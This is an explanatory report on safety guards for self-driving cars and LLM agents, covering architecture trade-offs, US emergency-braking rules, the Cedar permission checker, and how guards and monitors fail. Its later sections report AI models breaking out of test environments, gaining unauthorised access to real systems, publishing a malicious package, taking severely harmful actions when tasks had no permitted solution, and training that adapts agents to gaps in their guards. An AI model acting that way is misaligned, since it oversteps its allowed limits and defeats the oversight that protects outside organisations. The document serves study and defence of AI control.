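
Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if the software had driven all of those trips without a fatal collision, that record would support only a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one fatal collision in about 17,000 trips.

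### What each architecture can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to arrange perception, driving software and guards. In the table, the backup is a conventional program with its own simple sensors, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking.

| Architecture | What developers can assure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and driving software, no guard | Nothing | Any mistake in either |
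| Action guard that uses the same local model | The guard's program, but not the car's safety | Perception misses an obstacle |
| Action guard with a separate local model from a second learned perception system | No more than in the row above, unless something compares the models | Both perception systems miss an obstacle |
| Action guard that uses one local model built by two different perception systems | The car's safety, but only weakly | Both systems make the same mistake, or the software combines their results wrongly |
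| Simple verified backup | The car's safety against hazards that the backup covers | Other hazards, harsh stops and false alarms |
| Simple verified backup behind an action guard | The same as with the backup alone | Other hazards, and fewer harsh stops |

The second perception system in the third row could be simpler than the first, putting a generous "safety box" around every object without identifying it. In Tempe, such a system would not have lost the woman's earlier positions each time her classification changed. Bloomfield and Rushby think a simpler model is plausibly more trustworthy, but find this hard to demonstrate. Two separate models also sometimes produce conflicting results, and each conflict may cause a false alarm.

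Combining the results of several perception systems into one model avoids some of these disagreements, but the combining software can also go wrong. Uber's software combined the results from its cameras, radar and lidar in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its method as particularly poor and say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure them.

Only the last two rows can support strong claims, and only for the hazards that the backup covers. An emergency brake, for example, covers forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. If forward collisions made up 70% of the dangerous situations that a car's driving software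 caused, a perfect emergency brake would still leave the other 30%.

One reply to this objection is that a car has only a few possible responses in the last second, mainly braking and swerving, however the danger arises. A small set of simple guards might therefore be enough, provided developers could show that the guards always choose the right response. That choice still depends on perception, because swerving is safe only if the next lane is empty.

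### Making a crude backup tolerable

A simple backup may be safe and still make a car unpleasant to ride in. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of a cardboard box in the road. The driving software identifies the box correctly and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer with its own learned perception could have noticed an unidentified object earlier and changed lanes just in case.

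Developers cannot strongly assure this middle layer, but they need to claim only that it makes the backup's interventions rare, not that it keeps the car safe. They can test this claim by counting interventions in ordinary driving. Suppose the driving software alone would trigger the backup once in 100 hours, and the middle layer prevents 95% of these interventions. The backup then acts about once in 2,000 hours. About 6,000 hours of driving without an intervention would give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this.

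If the middle layer is much worse than its developers believe and prevents only half of the backup's interventions, the backup acts once in 200 hours. Passengers experience ten times as many hard stops, but a perfect backup still prevents every collision it covers. If the backup has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the worse middle layer raises the bound on missed interventions from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, on the cautious assumption that every intervention responds to a real danger. An assessor who gives the middle layer no credit would use a bound of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

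The layers can also interfere with each other. The driving software may plan a manoeuvre that is safe but close enough to another car to trigger the backup, so the software has to choose a different one. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want designers to develop all the layers together, though this makes it harder to keep the layers different from each other. A middle layer that changes lanes to avoid a box may also put the car beside another vehicle, where a forward-facing brake offers no protection.

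### Guards for small domains

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the range of conditions in which developers intend a machine to work. Uber's ODD, for example, covered mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a car's ODD into *micro-ODDs*, a term they take from Koopman and two colleagues, and giving each its own backup. One micro-ODD might be forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph.

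A narrower domain leaves fewer situations in R, so a sound guard can accept more. In slow traffic at 20 mph, a car with the braking assumed above can stop in about 10 metres. The guard can therefore wait until an obstacle is that close. At that distance, a bridge 5 metres above the radar is 27 degrees above the horizontal and easy to distinguish from a stopped car. On a highway, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that cameras with conventional image processing could cover a longer range, so that the car could slow early instead of braking hard.

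The car then needs a selector to recognise the current micro-ODD and turn on the right guard. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector could conceivably work without machine learning, but in their shorter paper they expect it to need machine learning. They hope the task is simple enough for a learned selector to be trustworthy.

This is a serious weakness, because every guard depends on the selector. If, on one demand in 1,000, the selector chooses the wrong guard and that guard does not act, the backup fails at least that often, however good the proofs about each guard are. Leaving all the guards on removes this risk but may bring back the false alarms that the micro-ODDs were meant to prevent.

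### The case for trusting learned perception

Many developers would rather improve perception than surround it with crude guards. Better perception can help a system detect danger earlier, avoid it more gently, and handle hazards that an emergency brake does not cover. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, several groups propose adapting the traditional assurance process. Developers would identify the hazards, write requirements, collect enough training examples to cover them all, and train the network with well-regarded tools.

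Showing that the examples are sufficient is difficult. Networks need so many examples that developers often use another AI system to label them, and that system can mislabel some. Researchers have also found *adversarial examples*, in which changes to an image too small for a person to notice make a network misidentify what it shows. Methods that guarantee resistance to such changes work only for relatively simple networks, not for a self-driving car's object detector. Even such a guarantee would show only that small changes do not alter the network's answer, which could still be wrong.

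A second argument relies on redundancy. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has promoted a design in which cameras build one picture of the road, and radar and lidar build another. If each system failed in one encounter in 10,000, both would fail together in one encounter in 100 million, but only if their failures were independent.

Physical differences between sensors give some reason to expect their failures to be partly independent. Darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. But if even one scene in 100,000 causes both systems to fail, they fail together at least 1,000 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. Using different sensors also does not prevent mistakes in interpreting their signals. In Tempe, radar and lidar had both detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact.

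Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers seem to keep finding rare, difficult scenes as they collect more data. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a scene.

They concede that developers can gain modest confidence in independence by testing. A large fleet could reasonably test two perception systems together on 300,000 encounters and claim a joint failure probability below 10⁻⁵. The remaining factor of 1,000 needed to reach 10⁻⁸ would rest on assuming independence.

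Bloomfield and Rushby's long-term proposal also involves better perception. Most perception software infers objects from sensor readings. In their design, the software would instead use its local model to predict the next readings, and correct the model when the predictions are wrong. If a car ahead suddenly disappeared, the readings would contradict the prediction, and the software might infer that something was hiding the car, such as a white truck against bright clouds. Such a system would retain accumulated information that Uber's software threw away. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to justify only modest confidence, so they would still add a conventional backup.

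### Emergency braking in American law

Most new cars already have something like this backup. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that twenty carmakers had fitted automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of their American vehicles by the end of 2023. These systems met only voluntary commitments, and some use machine learning.

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a stricter standard for new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. An alliance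 of carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case is still pending.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The 2029 deadline stands until a final rule replaces it, although NHTSA described the deadline as extended in its own headline. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models had difficulty at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

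The carmakers consider the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and predict that cars built to meet it will brake erratically. Their worry has a physical basis. With the delay and braking assumed above, a car travelling at 62 mph has to begin responding about 69 metres from a stopped vehicle, and at that distance a bridge 5 metres above the radar is only 4 degrees above the horizontal. The emergency brake on the Volvo in Tempe could prevent collisions with vehicles at speed differences of up to 31 mph, for which it would be enough to begin responding 21 metres away.

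Truck drivers have already told regulators about such false alarms, saying that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves had set off their emergency brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. In May 2023 NHTSA began investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which had stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them. The investigation is still open.

Passing the government's tests would not by itself make an emergency brake an assured backup for a self-driving car. To claim that the brake fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, its developers would need to test it in about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure. They would need separate evidence about false alarms. A self-driving car may also get into emergencies that human drivers rarely cause.

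## Guards for software agents and general-purpose AI

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling *tools*, other programs that can send an email, edit a file or pay a refund. The model only produces text. Conventional software reads that text and runs the tool it specifies, so developers can put a guard between the model and its tools to check each call before it runs.

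Guarding a software agent is often easier than guarding a self-driving car, where the guard needs learned perception to locate pedestrians. If an online shop's agent asks to refund $300 on an order, the guard can look up the order in the shop's database.

### Harms that a rule can define

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) call a safety property *boundary-enforceable* if it depends only on the requested action, its outside effect and the state of the system, and not on what the model's text means. Unauthorised network connections, irreversible payments and the destruction of files can violate such properties. The definition excludes truthfulness and deception. The table gives examples for a shop or office agent.

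| Harm | Rule that a guard can check | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Each refund is below $500 | Whether the customer was owed a refund |
| Damage to files | The agent writes only inside one folder | Whether what it writes there is correct |
| Leaked data | The agent opens no network connection | Whether its reply to the user reveals a secret |
| Deceiving a customer | The customer confirms each payment on a separate screen | Whether the agent misled the customer into confirming |
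| Bad medical advice | None | Whether the advice is sound |

A guard can be called perfect only if someone can state what counts as a failure. This is easy for the refund limit. For misleading advice, two experts may disagree about whether the guard should have stopped a particular answer, and nobody can write down the property that a proof would have to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual standard for such work as "I know it when I see it". An assessor can still measure a checker's failure rate by how often it disagrees with a panel of experts, but this doesn't give a probability that the checker is perfect.

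*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested a guard that checks tool requests against formal rules. When the harm was in the text of the agent's reply, attacks on customer-service and travel agents still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

### The Cedar permission checker

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing permissions. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids certain requests based on who makes the request, the action, the resource it affects, and any further conditions. A shop could write one rule that permits refunds below $500 and another that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. It would therefore reject a $600 refund, which no rule permits, and a $100 refund on a four-month-old order, which the second rule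 forbids.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that runs outside the agent's code and checks the agent's tool requests against Cedar rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the service is separate because hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads can override any limits set by its prompt or training, so developers should treat the language model as untrusted.

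*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains what the proofs cover. The team wrote a simplified version of Cedar in Lean, a language with its own proof checker, and proved seven properties of it. Four of these are that a satisfied "forbid" rule always blocks the request, that Cedar allows nothing without a "permit" rule, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that every function finishes. The team found four bugs while working on the proofs.

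Customers run a different program, written in Rust, which has about 15,700 lines compared with 1,700 for the Lean version. The team runs both programs on millions of random inputs to find disagreements, and separately tests the parts that have no Lean version. These tests found 21 bugs, but Disselkoen and colleagues list nine others that the tests missed. One was a mistake in how the Rust program decided whether something belongs to a group. A mistake of that kind could defeat a rule that forbids interns from paying refunds. The team fixed this bug before making the code public.

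An assessor therefore can't treat the proofs as showing that the product is perfect. The guard's probability of non-perfection (pnp) has to include the chance that the Rust program behaves differently from the Lean version on some input that random tests have not covered. In 2024 the team thought the tools for proving Rust code directly were too limited. AI-written proofs may now make direct proof practical.

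If a Cedar rule causes an error, for instance because it refers to information missing from the request, Cedar ignores it. Ignoring a "permit" rule is harmless, but ignoring a "forbid" rule may let a dangerous request through. Developers can avoid this by running Cedar's validator, which checks the rules against a description of the requests they will receive. The team proved that the Lean version of the validator never accepts a rule that could cause a type error, as long as the requests match the description. Sankar and colleagues' guard instead refuses a request if any relevant rule causes an error.

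### What the policy's author still has to get right

AWS provides software that finds some mistakes in the rules. It can detect a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which no customer can be, or one that permits every discount because it covers both orders of 100 items or more and orders of fewer than 100. It cannot detect that the shop wrote $500 when it meant $50.

The author must also decide where the guard's facts come from. In AWS's example of the 90-day rule, the language model supplies the order date as an input to the tool. If the model gives the wrong date, Cedar correctly applies the rule to a false date and may allow the refund. The customer's tier, by contrast, comes from login credentials that the model cannot alter. A careful author would take the date from the shop's own records.

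A rule that checks one request at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the $500 limit would allow ten refunds of $400 unless the shop's software gives Cedar a running total. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring generally guarantees safety only one or a few steps ahead.

A language model can also write the rules. AWS offers translation from plain English into Cedar, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one component drafts Cedar rules from an agent's instructions and others review the drafts. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, such translations are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning.

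The results from Sankar and colleagues show that a guard can be correct while the policy it enforces is incomplete. On customer-service tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 requests that the formal rules forbid, and guarded agents carried out none. A language model also judged the runs against the full written instructions. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs in which the guard explained its refusals to the agent. An audit of the 88 flagged runs with the guard found that the judge was sometimes wrong. In other cases, the agent had broken a requirement that had no formal rule, or the system had wrongly recorded that a customer had confirmed a request. Further proofs about the guard's program would not prevent missing rules or false records.

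A policy can also be too strict. In a second set of tests, a policy that let agents read data but not change anything cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the agents' success rate on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

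### Learned filters

Developers use learned filters for harms that no rule defines. These filters are models trained to recognise, for example, harmful content or attempts to extract private data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes how Cedar rules can use the results of such filters. A rule might block any request that the filter rates as harmful.

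Even a perfect permission checker would only ensure that the rule acts on the filter's rating, which may be wrong. Like a car's guard that relies on learned perception, the filter has a pnp close to 1, so the bound pA × pB hardly helps.

### When the agent adapts to the guard

The bound pA × pB assumes that the primary system is no more likely to fail when its guard is imperfect. If it is more likely to fail then, the higher probability has to replace pA. Training can cause this in an agent by unintentionally adapting the model to its guard. If the guard has a gap and the model earns a reward whenever it finishes a task, it also earns rewards for runs that happen to go through the gap, and training makes those runs more common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company added a monitoring classifier to its training environments and modified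 it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

A capable agent may also search for a gap during a task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one task in 1,000 and its guard has a 1% probability of being imperfect. The table shows how the bound changes if the agent makes such attempts more often when its guard has a gap to exploit.

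| Attempts per task when the guard is imperfect | Bound per task | Expected harmful actions in 10,000 tasks, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (no adaptation) | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 1 (complete adaptation) | 10⁻² | 100 |

In the last row, the bound is pB alone rather than a product, so the agent's good record in tests no longer lowers it. To get back to a bound of 10⁻⁵, the developers would need a pB of 10⁻⁵, which is a tenth of the lowest value that Littlewood and Rushby call credible.

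Adaptation does less to weaken a claim about the system's whole lifetime. The chance of at least one harmful action in 10,000 tasks is at most about 1% in every row, because even an agent that doesn't adapt will almost certainly make a forbidden attempt in that many tasks. Adaptation does change how much harm follows if the guard is imperfect and nobody notices.

An agent that searches for the guard's mistakes weakens a claim of quasi-perfection more, because its requests are not the random demands that the claim assumes. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 10¹² requests might then appear within a day. Cedar's validator, for example, never finished on certain inputs, and random testing missed this bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate one of them. Long failure-free operation is therefore weak evidence that a guard will withstand an adaptive agent.

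A proof that covers every possible request is much better evidence. Moon and Varshney model the AI as a source of arbitrary requests and prove that the guarding software enforces its policy for all of them. They applied this method to PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building agents. If the proof and everything it relies on are right, neither training nor searching will find a gap.

However, the proof does not restore the product, because pB still includes the chance that something the proof relies on is wrong. According to Moon and Varshney, it relies on the policy, the verification tools and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the guard. They leave the operating system and hardware to other protections, and mention a flaw in Linux that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

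Developers can try to limit adaptation by keeping the guard out of training and telling the agent little about it, but this makes the agent less useful. Sankar and colleagues found that when the guard explained which rule a request had broken, agents sent fewer blocked requests (719 instead of 983) and more often found an acceptable way to proceed. An adaptive agent would also learn more about the guard from these explanations.

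### Test environments that were not isolated

The simplest guard for a software agent is to isolate it by running it on computers with no outside connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this failed. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers on a practice network. It told the models that they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

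The models' task was to attack, so an assessor had to assume pA was close to 1. Even without adaptation, the safety of these tests depended entirely on the isolation. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The isolation software may have had no faults, but someone had configured it wrongly. A claim that a guard is perfect therefore has to cover its configuration as well as its code, and a new configuration needs new evidence.

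Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real systems. This is not the failure rate of the isolation, because an open connection is a form of imperfection that persists across runs until somebody closes it, and whether a model used it depended on the task. When Anthropic simulated some of the conditions with a task that had no solution within the permitted limits, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models in about 30%.

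Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every test. The method of verification matters because neither company knew that the connection was open. Comparing the settings with their own description of the environment might only have confirmed the mistake, whereas a program that tried to reach the internet from inside the environment would have found the connection. If 1% of environments had an open connection and such a program missed 1% of those, one environment in 10,000 would still be open when a test began.

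Anthropic also tested its learned monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which examine the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated as true the model's repeated, mistaken statements that its surroundings were simulated.

### Guaranteed safe AI

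Bloomfield and Rushby argue for guards because they see no way to make a language model dependable by changing the model itself. In their view, everything such a model produces is a "hallucination", and training suppresses the harmful ones only imperfectly because there are huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. They compare reducing risk by adjusting the model to having a fox guard a henhouse. They accept that where AI does most of the work, the guard will probably need AI too, although conventional software can check some answers that only AI can find. They ask that AI checkers differ from the systems they check and be demonstrably more reliable, which is a demanding condition if the agent is one of the most capable models available.

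*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a rival, more ambitious approach: giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

Bloomfield and Rushby's (2024) more detailed criticism, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, is that guaranteed safe AI includes only three of the eight steps into which they divide the engineering of a critical system. The missing steps include the three they consider most important and most likely to go wrong: analysing the hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with them, and making an overall assurance case. They trace failures in modern aircraft to the requirements, and say that no accident has resulted from failing to verify that a system met them.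 The refund agent has the same weakness, since a verifier can prove that every refund is below $500 without anyone having considered repeated refunds.

Supporters of the programme reply that it does not depend on proving a failure rate of zero. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes in this approach systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability, though it acknowledges that the world models remain hard to construct. This reply answers the charge that the programme promises certainty, but it does not supply the missing steps, and a guaranteed probability of meeting a specification is little help if the specification is wrong.

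Boundary-enforceable properties avoid much of the difficulty with world models. To enforce a ban on network connections, a guard needs to know whether a request opens one, not what would happen afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified the labour of writing specifications and proofs as an obstacle, and Moon and Varshney present their work as a way to overcome it. They had language models write both for PocketFlow, and made sure that the models deriving the safety properties did not simply restate what the code already did.

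The programme, which the British government research agency ARIA funds under the name Safeguarded AI, has also moved in this direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes that every new leading model in the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A month earlier, Bloomfield and Rushby had called the dangers of superintelligent AI remote. ARIA cancelled a planned round of funding for specialised machine-learning research because it expected general models to gain the necessary abilities anyway, and decided to build a broader set of verification tools. Under its updated plan, fleets of AI agents would use these tools to produce verified software. ARIA now concentrates on applying the tools to cybersecurity.

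Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is itself a guard, but its operators would still have to work out which connections could cause harm and confirm that no traffic bypasses it.
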